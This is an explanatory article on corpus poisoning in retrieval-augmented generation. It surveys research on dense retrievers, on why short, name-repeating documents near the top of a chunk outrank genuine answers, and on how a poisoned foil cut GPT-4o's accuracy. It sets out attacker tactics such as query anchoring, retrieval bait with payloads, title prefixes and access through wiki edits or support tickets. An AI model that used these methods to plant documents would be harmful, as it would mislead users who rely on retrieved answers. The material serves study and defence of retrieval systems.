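# How planted documents can bias embedding-based retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation

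## How does a retrieval system choose what the language model reads?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions with the help of documents from a searchable collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's internal files, medical papers or part of the open web. For each question, a component called the retriever ranks the documents in the collection, and the language model receives the question along with the few top-ranked texts. Operators like RAG because a language model's own knowledge ends with its training data, while they can add documents to the collection at any time.

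Anyone who can add a text to the collection can write it to rank near the top for chosen questions, whether or not it answers them. The language model then uses that text when it answers. Retrieval bait is a document written this way, or the part of it that makes it rank highly. Corpus poisoning is the broader term for adding documents to a searchable collection to change what a system retrieves or answers, without retraining any model.

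### From the collection to the top-k

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone asking who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage about the actor who played the villain Sauron would answer the question, and a good retriever should find that passage even though it doesn't contain the phrase "bad guy".

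A retrieval system does most of its computation before it receives a question. Karpukhin and colleagues, for example, split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. Each block is a chunk, the piece of a document that the system embeds and retrieves as one unit. A neural network called the encoder converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in this case) that represents the text. The encoder is built to give related texts similar lists. The system computes each embedding once and stores it in an index. When a question arrives, a second encoder converts it into a list of the same length, and the retriever finds the stored lists most similar to it. The k highest-ranked chunks are called the top-k. A retriever that ranks chunks by embedding similarity is called a dense retriever.

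In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined this retriever to a text-generating model and called the combination RAG. The generator received the question with the retrieved text pasted next to it. With 21 million chunks and a k of 10, only about one chunk in two million affects an answer.

Commercial products follow the same basic steps. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file search tool by default splits files into chunks of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. It uses embeddings of 256 numbers and passes at most 20 chunks to the language model. The tool also rewrites the user's question before searching, so the retriever may compare the chunks with different text from what the user typed.

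Encoding passages before a question arrives matters for security. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that more discriminating ways of comparing a question with a passage exist, but these need both texts at once, so the system can't compute anything about the passages in advance. With stored embeddings, a chunk's list of numbers depends only on the chunk and the encoder. Someone who has a copy of the encoder can therefore calculate how well a planted text will score for a given question without seeing the documents it will compete with. They can't tell how it will rank, because that also depends on the competing documents' scores.

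### Similarity, with numbers

Dense retrievers mostly measure similarity with either the dot product or cosine similarity. Both treat an embedding as a vector, an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. The dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results, so for (a, b) and (c, d) it is ac + bd. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, where the length of (a, b) is the square root of a² + b². It depends only on the angle between the arrows, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For unit vectors, which have length 1, the two measures are equal.

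Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds, and a question's embedding were (1, 0). The collection holds a report at (0.6, 0.8), which covers the question's subject and another one, and a short note at (0.95, 0.31), which covers only the question's subject. All three vectors have length 1, up to rounding. The report scores 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the note scores 0.95. If k is 1, the language model receives only the note. This would happen even if the report contained the correct answer and the note contained a false one or none, because the scores don't depend on which text is true or which one holds the answer.

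The choice of measure matters when vectors differ in length. If the report's embedding were three times as long, at (1.8, 2.4), its dot product with the question would rise to 1.8, well above the note's, while its cosine would stay at 0.6. Under the dot product, a text can therefore rank higher because of its vector's length as well as its direction.

An encoder produces one vector for every token, and the system has to reduce these to a single vector for the whole text. Mean pooling averages them. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) use mean pooling in E5, a family of embedding models, and compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. Karpukhin and colleagues instead add a special token to the text and use the encoder's output at that token's position as the embedding of the whole text.

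If every token about the question's subject had the vector (1, 0) and every token about the other subject had (0, 1), a report with three tokens on the first subject for every four on the second would average to (3/7, 4/7). Rescaling that to length 1 gives the (0.6, 0.8) in the example. The report scores lower because it covers a second subject, even if the part on the first contains everything the asker needs. Real token vectors are messier, because each one also reflects the words around it. Wang and colleagues call it an open question whether a fixed-length embedding can encode all the information in a long document.

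### What training rewards

The encoder's notion of similarity comes from contrastive training. The raw material is pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training adjusts the encoder so that the two members of a pair move closer together, while the question moves away from passages that belong to something else, the negatives. For a question q with matching passage p⁺ and negatives p₁ to pₙ, the quantity to minimise is

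$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where s is the similarity score and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply training distinguishes between close scores. The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as that passage pulls ahead of the negatives. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.01. At that setting a lead of just 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies a passage's weight by e, about 2.7.

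Good negatives are expensive to label, so developers reuse passages matched to other questions in the same training batch. In a batch of 128 question–passage pairs, each question has its own passage as the match and the other 127 as negatives, which adds almost no computation. *Dense Passage Retrieval* used batches of that size; Wang and colleagues used batches of 32,768. *GRACE* (2025) still presents these in-batch negatives as common practice. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes the usual training as two rounds, a large one on loosely labelled pairs and then a smaller one on human-labelled data with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble a match but aren't one. Karpukhin and colleagues gave each question one hard negative, a passage that shares most of the question's words but lacks the answer.

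To train the encoder, Wang and colleagues collected pairs of related texts, including Reddit posts with their comments, Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers, and titles of scientific papers with their abstracts. They kept a pair only if a first version of the model ranked the passage among its top two against a million random ones, which left about 270 million pairs. This filter tests relatedness, so an on-topic comment passes as easily when it is wrong as when it is right. Hard negatives push the encoder further towards passages that hold answers, but only through the questions in the training set. For a new question, the retriever has no list of correct answers to check a passage against, so it ranks passages by how closely they resemble the kind of text that accompanied similar questions in training.

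### Keyword ranking, hybrid retrieval and rerankers

Keyword ranking is an older alternative to dense retrieval, and its standard formula is BM25 (Best Matching 25). BM25 gives a document points for each word of the question that it contains. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a length correction keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words. BM25 ignores word order. It cannot retrieve documents that share no words with the question, a weakness that Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) call the lexical gap in *BEIR*. For example, a passage that says "villain" gets no points for the words "bad guy" in a question.

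Whether a dense retriever or BM25 performs better depends on where the questions come from. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with their dense retriever and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the dense retriever's 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the people who wrote the SQuAD questions, who had the passage in front of them and reused its vocabulary. In query anchoring, an attacker creates the same overlap by copying the words of an expected question into a document to raise its rank.

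Hybrid retrieval combines keyword and embedding rankings. An early version in *Dense Passage Retrieval* added the BM25 score to 1.1 times the embedding similarity. A common alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, uses a document's position in each list instead of its scores. The document receives 1/(60 + rank) from each list, where 60 is a conventional constant, and the system sorts documents by their total. A document that is twentieth in both lists gets 0.025, so it ranks above one that is first in one list and absent from the other, which gets 0.016. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide for developers describes separate weights for the two lists, so an operator can favour matching words or matching meaning.

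A reranker is a second, slower model that processes the question and each candidate together, then reorders the candidates. This avoids compressing each text into a single vector, and *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) credits this direct scoring with better precision than embedding similarity. The model must run once per candidate, so systems apply it only to a short list from the first stage. Thakur and colleagues compared ten retrieval methods on 18 datasets and found that rerankers were among the most accurate on average, but also among the most computationally demanding. BM25 was a strong baseline and often outperformed dense retrievers on material unlike their training data. OpenAI's file search tool searches by keyword and by embedding, then reranks the results.

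### What the attacker controls

A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. Here, the attacker can add text to a source that the system indexes, but cannot change the question, the models or anyone else's documents. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this threat model and also assumes that the attacker cannot change k. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, lists the technique as *RAG Poisoning* in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry includes content designed to be retrieved for one specific question.

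Attackers can get this kind of access by ordinary means. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikipedia edits, fake news posts, purpose-built websites and insiders with write access to a company's files. It also cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) adds Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records. For example, if a support desk feeds past tickets into its RAG system, any customer can add text to the collection by filing a ticket.

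Attackers differ in what they know about the model and the questions. In a white-box attack, they have the internal weights of the model under attack, here usually the retriever; in a black-box attack, they do not. White-box access is often realistic because many operators use public encoders that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one such model by February 2025. Attackers may also know the exact wording of the questions, only their subject, or almost nothing about them. Ben-Tov and Sharif test these cases separately because writing one text for many unseen questions is harder than writing one for a single known question.

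To change an answer, a planted text must first be in the top-k, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. It must also meet their generation condition by leading the language model to the attacker's answer, so that the model repeats the planted claim or follows the planted instruction. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A bare copy of the question can score extremely well but asserts nothing, while a persuasive falsehood may never reach the top-k. Attackers therefore commonly write one part of a document to secure its rank and another, the payload, to carry the false claim or instruction.

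A language model's answer depends on what it learned in training as well as on the retrieved documents. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues on Natural Questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the correct answer. Knowledge from training can protect against a planted falsehood, but it helps little on subjects that are newer than the training data or private to a company, which are the usual reasons for installing RAG. An analyst who reads the retrieved passages directly can be harmed by the retrieval of planted documents alone, because each one takes a place in the top-k and can push out a relevant document. This loss of relevant documents is called evidence displacement.

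### Measuring an attack

Target exposure is the share of targeted questions whose top-k results include at least one planted document written for that question. Sung and colleagues set k to 10 and separately count planted documents written for other questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif's "appeared@k" is nearly the same measure, but any planted passage counts.

Exposure does not measure damage to the rest of the ranking. Researchers measure that with nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first ten results put relevant documents at the top. *LaPraDoR* (2022) gives a simple form in which a relevant document at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total and an irrelevant one adds nothing. The total is then divided by the highest total that any ordering could reach. If a question has only one relevant document and it ranks first, the score is 1. If five planted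 documents push it down to sixth, the score drops to 1/log₂(7), about 0.36. The document is still in the top ten, but a system with a k of 5 would no longer retrieve it. A planted document in tenth place, below every relevant one, may not change nDCG@10 at all, so both exposure and ranking quality need to be reported.

Attack success rate reflects both retrieval and generation. Zou and colleagues define it as the fraction of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If planted documents reach the top-k for 90 of 100 targeted questions and the language model repeats the false answer for 50, target exposure is 90% and the attack success rate is 50%. Sung and colleagues measure only retrieval and warn against reading their exposure figures as success rates.

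Their collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents and 300 test questions) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents and 323 questions), come from Thakur and colleagues' BEIR benchmark. Each lists the documents that count as relevant to each question, but Sung and colleagues caution that such lists in BEIR are incomplete. When Thakur and colleagues filled in missing entries for another BEIR dataset, on COVID-19 research, the scores of methods other than keyword ranking rose markedly. It is therefore safer to compare nDCG@10 scores with and without the planted documents in the same collection than to treat one score as an absolute measure of a retriever's quality.

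## Why do short, repetitive documents outrank ones that hold the answer?

A long report can rank below a short note because each subject it covers pulls its embedding in a different direction. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a document's length affects its score in real retrievers. It also tested the effects of where the answer appears in the document, how the text spells a name, how often it repeats that name, and whether it contains the answer at all.

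Fayyaz and colleagues needed documents in which they could change one thing and leave the rest alone, so they used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts as triples. Each triple has a head entity (what the fact is about), a relation, and a tail entity (what completes the fact), as in (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns this triple into the question "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", whose answer is the tail entity. The researchers chose questions for which a single sentence in the article named both entities and supplied the evidence. They then moved that sentence, isolated it, or swapped it for another to control where the answer appeared and whether the document contained it.

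Each test used 250 questions, with two versions of a document for each. The retriever scored both versions, and Fayyaz and colleagues summarised the 250 differences with a paired t-statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. A t above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Because t grows with the number of pairs, it reflects how consistent an effect is more than how large it is. Dividing t by √250, about 15.8, gives the average difference in standard deviations, so a t of 2 is about an eighth of a standard deviation and a t of 16 is about one.

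### One property at a time

The brevity test includes a question about which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. One document is a single sentence saying that "Lost Verizon" is an episode of *The Simpsons*. The other adds the broadcast date and the plot after the same sentence. Both answer the question, and the retrievers consistently scored the single sentence higher. A person might well prefer it too, since it wastes no words. The preference is harmful when only the longer document has the answer.

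In one test of position, the question is which country Wonyong Sung is a citizen of. The document lists people with the Korean given name Won-yong, and the line describing Sung as a South Korean professor comes first in one version and last in the other. All six retrievers tested scored the document higher when that line came first. The effect was largest in Dragon-RoBERTa and in the version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled relevant passages.

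The literal-match test uses people and places that have more than one name. For a question about when "Seyhun" was born, one version of the article uses that name and the other uses "Houshang Seyhoun". The version that matched the question's spelling scored higher in every retriever, by roughly one standard deviation (t between 13.3 and 17.2). Query anchoring exploits this because an attacker can write a name exactly as they expect users to type it. Rewriting the question before the search might reduce the advantage.

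The repetition test compares two versions of a document about James Paul Maher, a US congressman. Both open with the sentence that gives his birthplace, followed by two more sentences, which name him again in only one version. The retrievers scored that version higher. Fayyaz and colleagues also sorted documents by length and by number of mentions, and found that scores rose with mentions and fell with length. In ordinary text these effects partly offset each other, because a longer document has more room to repeat a name.

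The remaining test compared documents that contained the answer with versions that didn't. For a question about the sister city of Leonessa, an Italian town, one document opens with the sentence that names its French twin, Gonesse. The other opens with a sentence about where Leonessa is, and the rest of the text is the same. The two Dragon models were best at telling the two versions apart. The original Contriever was worst, and scored the version without the answer higher on average. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to its training, which paired pieces of the same document but never paired a question with its answer.

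Brevity, literal matches and early position had the strongest effects across the six retrievers, and repetition had a weaker one. These surface properties often mattered more than whether the document contained the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues used DecompX to split similarity scores into contributions from individual words, and found that the entity's name contributed more than the answer did. This is probably because the question contains the name, so the encoder can match it, but the encoder has to infer what an answer would look like.

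The controlled tests don't measure how often each bias causes errors in ordinary searches. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval errors and judged that 33 involved a long document, 19 a missing answer and 11 a literal mismatch. Only two involved position. The sample is small, and one error could have several causes, but length appears to matter more in practice than its similar t-statistic suggests.

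### All the biases at once

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in one pair of documents. One document, which they call the foil, names the entity twice and adds a sentence that mentions it again without answering the question. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, that sentence is about the game's mixed reviews. The competing document puts the sentence with the answer between two copies of the same four sentences from an unrelated article. In the published example, text about a Nigerian town surrounds the statement that Ubisoft published the game.

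The eight retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tabulated scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of the 250 pairs, or 1 to 20 pairs. A retriever that considered only the answer would do so in every pair, and one that guessed would do so in half. The rate was 0.4% for the original Contriever and RetroMAE, 0.8% for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and Dragon-RoBERTa, 1.2% for Dragon+ and 2.4% for COCO-DR.

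The other two models did better than the rest, but still far worse than guessing, which would be right in about half the pairs. ColBERT v2 scored the document with the answer higher in 7.6% of pairs. It compares the question with the document token by token, which takes far more storage because it keeps a separate embedding for every token. ReasonIR-8B, which is much larger than the rest at about eight billion parameters, scored the document with the answer higher in 8.0% of pairs.

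The foil attracts retrievers but contains no false answer. To make a poisoned version, Fayyaz and colleagues added the sentence that holds the true answer, but replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one, so the document credited the game to Electronic Arts. Five of the six retrievers tested scored the poisoned document above the genuine one in all 250 pairs, and the sixth, the original Contriever, did so in 247.

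They then gave two OpenAI language models from 2024 one document at a time, with the question and an instruction to answer from the document. The models also answered without any document. GPT-4o judged whether each answer agreed with the correct one.

| Document supplied | GPT-4o mini, correct answers | GPT-4o, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Document with the answer | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| No document | 52.0% | 64.8% |
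| Foil | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Poisoned foil | 32.0% | 30.8% |

With the foil, GPT-4o scored almost as well as with no document. The small loss came partly from replies that the document didn't contain the information. The loss was much larger compared with retrieving the genuine document, as the score fell from 93.6% to 62.8%. The poisoned version took GPT-4o 34 points below its score with no document, so the model would have done better on these questions without retrieval. GPT-4o knew many more of the answers from training than GPT-4o mini did, but this gave it no extra protection.

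These figures are for a language model that reads one document and is told to rely on it. A real system that retrieves 5 or 10 passages might supply the poisoned text alongside genuine passages that contradict it. The table also reports accuracy. A model can be wrong without repeating the planted answer, so accuracy and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

### How averaging dilutes an answer

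A simplified version of mean pooling explains most of this pattern. Suppose every sentence has an embedding of length 1 and the document's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings. Of the n sentence embeddings, m point in exactly the same direction as the question's embedding. The others are orthogonal (at right angles) to the question's embedding and to each other.

Adding the sentence vectors gives the same direction as averaging them, so the sum is enough for the cosine. It extends m units in the question's direction and one unit in each of n − m other directions. By Pythagoras its length is √(m² + n − m), and its cosine similarity with the question is

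$$\cos\theta = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + n - m}}$$

One matching sentence among nine gives 1/√9, or 0.33. Three among nine give 3/√15, or 0.77, and three out of three give 1.

In this model, the document with the answer in the combined test would score 0.33 because only one of its nine sentences is useful. The foil consists only of three mentions of the entity, which don't have to match the question well. If all three had the same embedding, with a cosine of 0.5 to the question, their average would also have a cosine of 0.5, and the foil would still rank higher. A document that is loosely relevant throughout can therefore outrank one that surrounds a perfect answer with other material.

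The formula also predicts the correct direction of the effect in two of the single-bias tests, brevity and repetition. An answer sentence scores 1 alone but 0.33 alongside eight unrelated sentences. In the repetition test, adding two more sentences about the entity would keep the score at 1, whereas adding two unrelated sentences would reduce it to 1/√3, or 0.58. Repetition raises the score only when the document also contains unrelated material to outweigh, because a document entirely on the subject already scores 1, whatever its length.

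Retrievers that use the dot product without rescaling vectors to length 1 can penalise long documents even more. The dot product of the averaged vector and the question vector is m/n, so the three cases above would score 0.11, 0.33 and 1.

In a normal article, the surrounding text dilutes an answer less than the formula implies, because the sentences share a subject and so their embeddings aren't orthogonal. The combined test is unusually close to the idealised case because Fayyaz and colleagues took the surrounding sentences from a different article.

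Many encoders use a single token's output instead of averaging over all tokens. Four of the six retrievers in the single-bias tests use a special token's output, as Karpukhin and colleagues did, and the other two, both Contrievers, use mean pooling. Among newer models, BGE-M3, a widely used open model, also uses a special token, according to *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses the last token's output, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). In all of these models, each token's vector also depends on the words around it, so the encoder mixes information from different sentences before pooling.

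A weighted sum of sentence embeddings is still a fair approximation of a document's embedding. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) embedded documents whole and sentence by sentence, then found the weighted sum of sentence embeddings that best reproduced each document's embedding. Across eight models and five kinds of text, this sum accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average. They fitted the weights separately to each document, which raises that figure somewhat, and the weights were unequal.

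Dilution in a single embedding can't be the whole explanation, because ColBERT, which never compresses a document into one vector, also scored the foil higher in more than nine pairs out of ten. Single-vector models do still face a trade-off, since one embedding has to match the overall meaning of a text and also capture the fine details that a question may ask about. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls this the granularity dilemma.

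### Why the opening counts for more

The formula gives the same cosine whatever order the sentences come in, but real encoders give the opening extra weight. If the first of nine orthogonal sentences counts double, the document's vector has a length of √(4 + 8), or 3.46. A perfect answer then scores 2/3.46, or 0.58, if it comes first and 1/3.46, or 0.29, anywhere else.

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measured the imbalance on 10,000 SQuAD passages by comparing the embedding of each whole passage with separate embeddings of its beginning, middle and end. For OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-large, the average cosine similarity to the whole passage was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. The beginning was closest to the whole in all six models tested, both on SQuAD and on a second set of longer web passages, but on the second set the end was closer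 than the middle in three of the six.

Writers often summarise at the start, and a summary resembles the whole text, so these cosines alone don't prove a bias in the encoder. Rankings are better evidence. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* grouped 92,749 SQuAD questions by where the answer begins in its passage and left the passages unaltered. text-embedding-3-large had an nDCG@10 of 0.85 when the answer began within the first 100 characters and 0.71 when it began after the 500th. BM25, which ignores word order, scored 0.77 and 0.79 on the same two groups, so the questions with late answers weren't harder to match in general.

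Some recent models' scores drop much less. On the same groups, NV-Embed-v2 went from 0.93 to 0.91 and voyage-3-large, a commercial model, from 0.90 to 0.87. Many of these models were probably trained on SQuAD, but the results were similar on the longer web passages, which had new questions written by a language model. On those passages, BGE-M3 fell from 0.89 for answers in the first third to 0.80 for answers in the last third, while NV-Embed-v2 stayed at about 0.88.

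How closely an embedding matches a text's opening is also a poor predictor of how much retrieval suffers when the answer comes late. On SQuAD, the whole-text embeddings of NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct were more similar to the beginning than to the end by nearly the same margin. But nDCG@10 for late answers fell by 0.07 with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, about three times the drop with NV-Embed-v2. Assessing a system for position bias therefore requires testing its rankings directly.

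The 2024 studies that first described the effect altered the texts, which made it possible to separate the encoder's behaviour from writers' habits. Lee and colleagues inserted irrelevant placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end of documents. An insertion at the beginning changed the embedding most, reducing its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than an insertion at the end. When they shuffled the sentences of each document, whichever sentence came first still tended to get the most weight. The correlation between position and weight was weak, between −0.08 and −0.13 depending on how the model encodes word positions, but far too consistent to be due to chance.

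In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) traced the bias toward the start of a document through the training of a single retriever. For 1,130 MS MARCO queries, they moved the relevant passage to ten different points in its document. Retrieval improved when the passage came first and worsened when it came anywhere else. RepLLaMA, a retriever with seven billion parameters, showed the same bias, so greater size didn't remove it.

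The bias toward openings was absent after the model's initial language training, in which it learned to fill in missing words. It appeared once contrastive training began. Each matching pair in that training was two random excerpts from the same document, so the task itself did not favor openings. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the bias came from the web documents, which often put their most representative material first. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO then made the bias worse. In that collection, the relevant passage typically starts early, at a median of 746 characters into the document, and few examples have the answer further down.

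Lee and colleagues hypothesize a different cause. When a training text is too long for the model, developers usually cut off the end, so the model is trained more on early positions than on late ones. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model without truncation to check this.

Evidence from image search suggests that the order of the training text explains only part of the bias. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, trained two versions of a model that matches images with long captions, one on ordinary captions and one on captions with shuffled sentences. When they moved the opening segment of each test caption to the end, the share of searches that put the right image first dropped by 30 percentage points in the ordinary model and by 20 in the shuffled one. Both versions started from a model already trained on captions in their normal order, so some of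 the remaining bias may come from that training.

The type of pooling doesn't seem decisive. Coelho and colleagues found the same bias towards the beginning of a document whether they averaged token vectors or used the model's decoder to produce a single vector. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* suggests that NV-Embed-v2 is robust because of its more elaborate pooling layer, but didn't test this by removing the layer. Whatever the cause, matching words raise a document's rank more when they appear near its beginning, which is one reason a heading or title prefix can be effective for an attacker.

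### How far the results apply

The combined test is a worst case by design. Its genuine document has one sentence with the answer, surrounded by unrelated text, and few real documents look like that. The test also compares only two documents at a time, so it doesn't measure target exposure. A foil that outranks one badly diluted document may still rank below dozens of good ones in a real collection.

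The same retrievers do reasonably well under normal conditions. When Fayyaz and colleagues tested them on 105,925 documents from their version of Re-DocRED, without foils, Dragon+ found 63% of the relevant documents within its first ten results. Its 1.2% result in the combined test shows how badly it can fail when every surface property favours the wrong document, but is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary searches.

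Each question also comes from a template that names one entity and asks for one fact, which makes the entity's name unusually important. A question such as "why did the project run late?" may contain no name for a document to repeat. The biases could be weaker for such questions, or repeating other words could have the same effect, but these experiments can't show which.

Most of the retrievers tested are small and old by current standards. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) found that the strongest retrievers are now dense models built from text-generating language models. NV-Embed-v2 came first on several of its benchmarks, including BEIR. Of the eight retrievers in the combined test, ReasonIR-8B is the closest to this group, and its 8.0% result is a reason to doubt that scale alone solves the problem. The position results for NV-Embed-v2 show that position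 bias, at least, can become small. Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on the embedding models of 2026, so the size of the brevity, literal and repetition effects in those models is unknown.

The nearest recent evidence concerns another way a passage can score well without answering the question. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether eight retrieval models, including two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, favour passages that name the answer their training has made most probable. For each question, they measured how much more probability the model assigned to the standard answer than to an alternative of the same type. They then compared the retrieval scores of two template sentences that differed only in the answer they named.

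The stronger the model's expectation, the larger the advantage of the sentence that matched it. The correlation was positive in all eight retrievers, ranging from 0.21 in DPR (Karpukhin et al.) to 0.52 in the smaller Qwen3 model. A harder version compared a sentence that had the expected answer but the wrong relation with one that had the right relation but the alternative answer. For a question about someone's sibling, the first sentence might name the sibling but describe some other connection between the two people. Here the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.30, but still all positive.

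Avigad and colleagues used only questions for which the model already favoured the standard answer, so their results don't show how common the effect is in ordinary searches. The effect could hinder some attacks, because a planted falsehood about a famous subject will usually name something the encoder doesn't favour. It would equally hinder a genuine document that corrects an outdated fact. It probably offers no protection for a company's private files, where the encoder has little basis for favouring any particular answer.

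## Do headings, titles and layout change a document's rank?

An encoder receives a string of characters that other software has extracted from a file. Large type, bold print and white space affect an embedding only if that software turns them into characters or uses them to divide the text. The extracted text may include formatting marks, such as the hash signs that label headings in Markdown or the tags in a web page. A title or heading may also put particular words at the start of a chunk, where encoders tend to give them extra weight, and the system may use headings to decide where to cut a document into chunks. Experiments often change several of these factors at once, so it isn't always clear which one affected the ranking.

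### Markup

Botello, Padilla and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing markup alone in *How Can AI Find My Model?*, a study of a search engine for simulation models. They stored 40 models in XML, which wraps every item in named tags, and again in the more compact JSON-LD. For questions that named the concepts to look for, embedding search had an average nDCG@5 (a measure of ranking quality over the first five results) of 0.43 with XML and 0.44 with JSON-LD. The average rose to 0.59 when the researchers added a short plain-language description of each model.

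The added words mattered far more than the change of format. This evidence is weak because the study used only 15 questions and converting the content to JSON-LD also condensed it. A cleaner experiment would embed the same words with and without Markdown, but no one seems to have published one.

The keyword search method BM25 treats a tag name like any other term, and an XML file may repeat the tag "stock" for every quantity that a model accumulates. Botello and colleagues suggest this is why XML sometimes beat JSON-LD without descriptions in keyword searches for vaguer questions.

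### Where the cuts fall, and what goes in front

In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) tested four ways of using a document's structure. The first is to cut the text at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length. The second is to start each chunk with a heading path, which consists of the document's title and the headings above that chunk. The third is to have a language model write a note of up to 80 tokens explaining where each chunk fits in its document. The fourth is to search first for promising sections and then for chunks inside them.

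Any text in front of a chunk changes its embedding, so a heading path might improve retrieval for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To check this, Kuehlkamp and colleagues made a placebo version of the collection, in which each chunk received a heading path from a different document. These paths were unrelated to the chunks' text but matched the real paths in format, depth and typical length. They also matched the average size of the fixed-length chunks to that of the section-based ones, at roughly 250 tokens, because shorter chunks could have scored better for their length alone.

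The comparison used 200 Wikipedia articles, with 951 questions written by a language model, and 1,585 research papers from the QASPER dataset, with 4,303 questions from human readers. The main score is a version of nDCG@10 that credits a chunk only for evidence that higher-ranked chunks haven't covered.

| Change | Wikipedia | QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting at section boundaries instead of fixed lengths | +0.041 | +0.019 |
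| Adding each chunk's own heading path | +0.011 | +0.009 |
| Using its own heading path instead of the placebo | +0.010 | +0.016 |
| Using section cuts and heading paths instead of fixed lengths and model-written notes | +0.022 | +0.012 |
| Searching in two stages instead of one | −0.033 | −0.015 |

Where the text was cut into chunks mattered two to four times as much as the heading path. The placebo prefix scored the same as no prefix on Wikipedia (0.403) and lower on QASPER (0.109 against 0.117). Heading paths therefore helped because of the information they gave about the chunk. The benefit was small, with heading paths beating the placebo on average by about a tenth of the standard deviation across questions. Most of the benefit came from the first level of the path, although Kuehlkamp and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

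Two-stage search did worse because the first stage often discarded the section that held the evidence. On QASPER, that stage kept a section with evidence for only 17% to 20% of questions.

A language model wrote the headings in these comparisons after reading each document with its original headings removed and dividing it into sections. The original headings scored 0.013 higher than the generated ones on Wikipedia, but the difference on QASPER was too small to distinguish from chance. All the results come from two embedding models in one family, BGE.

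### Title chains and the measurement trap

*Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (Yang, 2026) reports a larger gain on a private collection of Markdown documents. Yang split the documents at their headings, merged neighbouring paragraphs that had similar embeddings, and put the chain of titles in front of each chunk. Over 1,600 questions, the average MRR@5 (mean reciprocal rank) rose from 0.374 to 0.463. This measure gives a question 1 point if its first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and nothing if the top five contain none. The gain combines the effects of all three steps, and the results on Wikipedia and QASPER suggest that the new chunk boundaries could account for much of it.

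To isolate the effect of titles, Yang removed them from 4,027 chunks, embedded the chunks again and repeated the searches. The top result changed for 86.9% of questions, and only 8% of questions kept the same top five. To see whether the new results were better, the two language models that had graded the original results also graded the new ones. Agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.45 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

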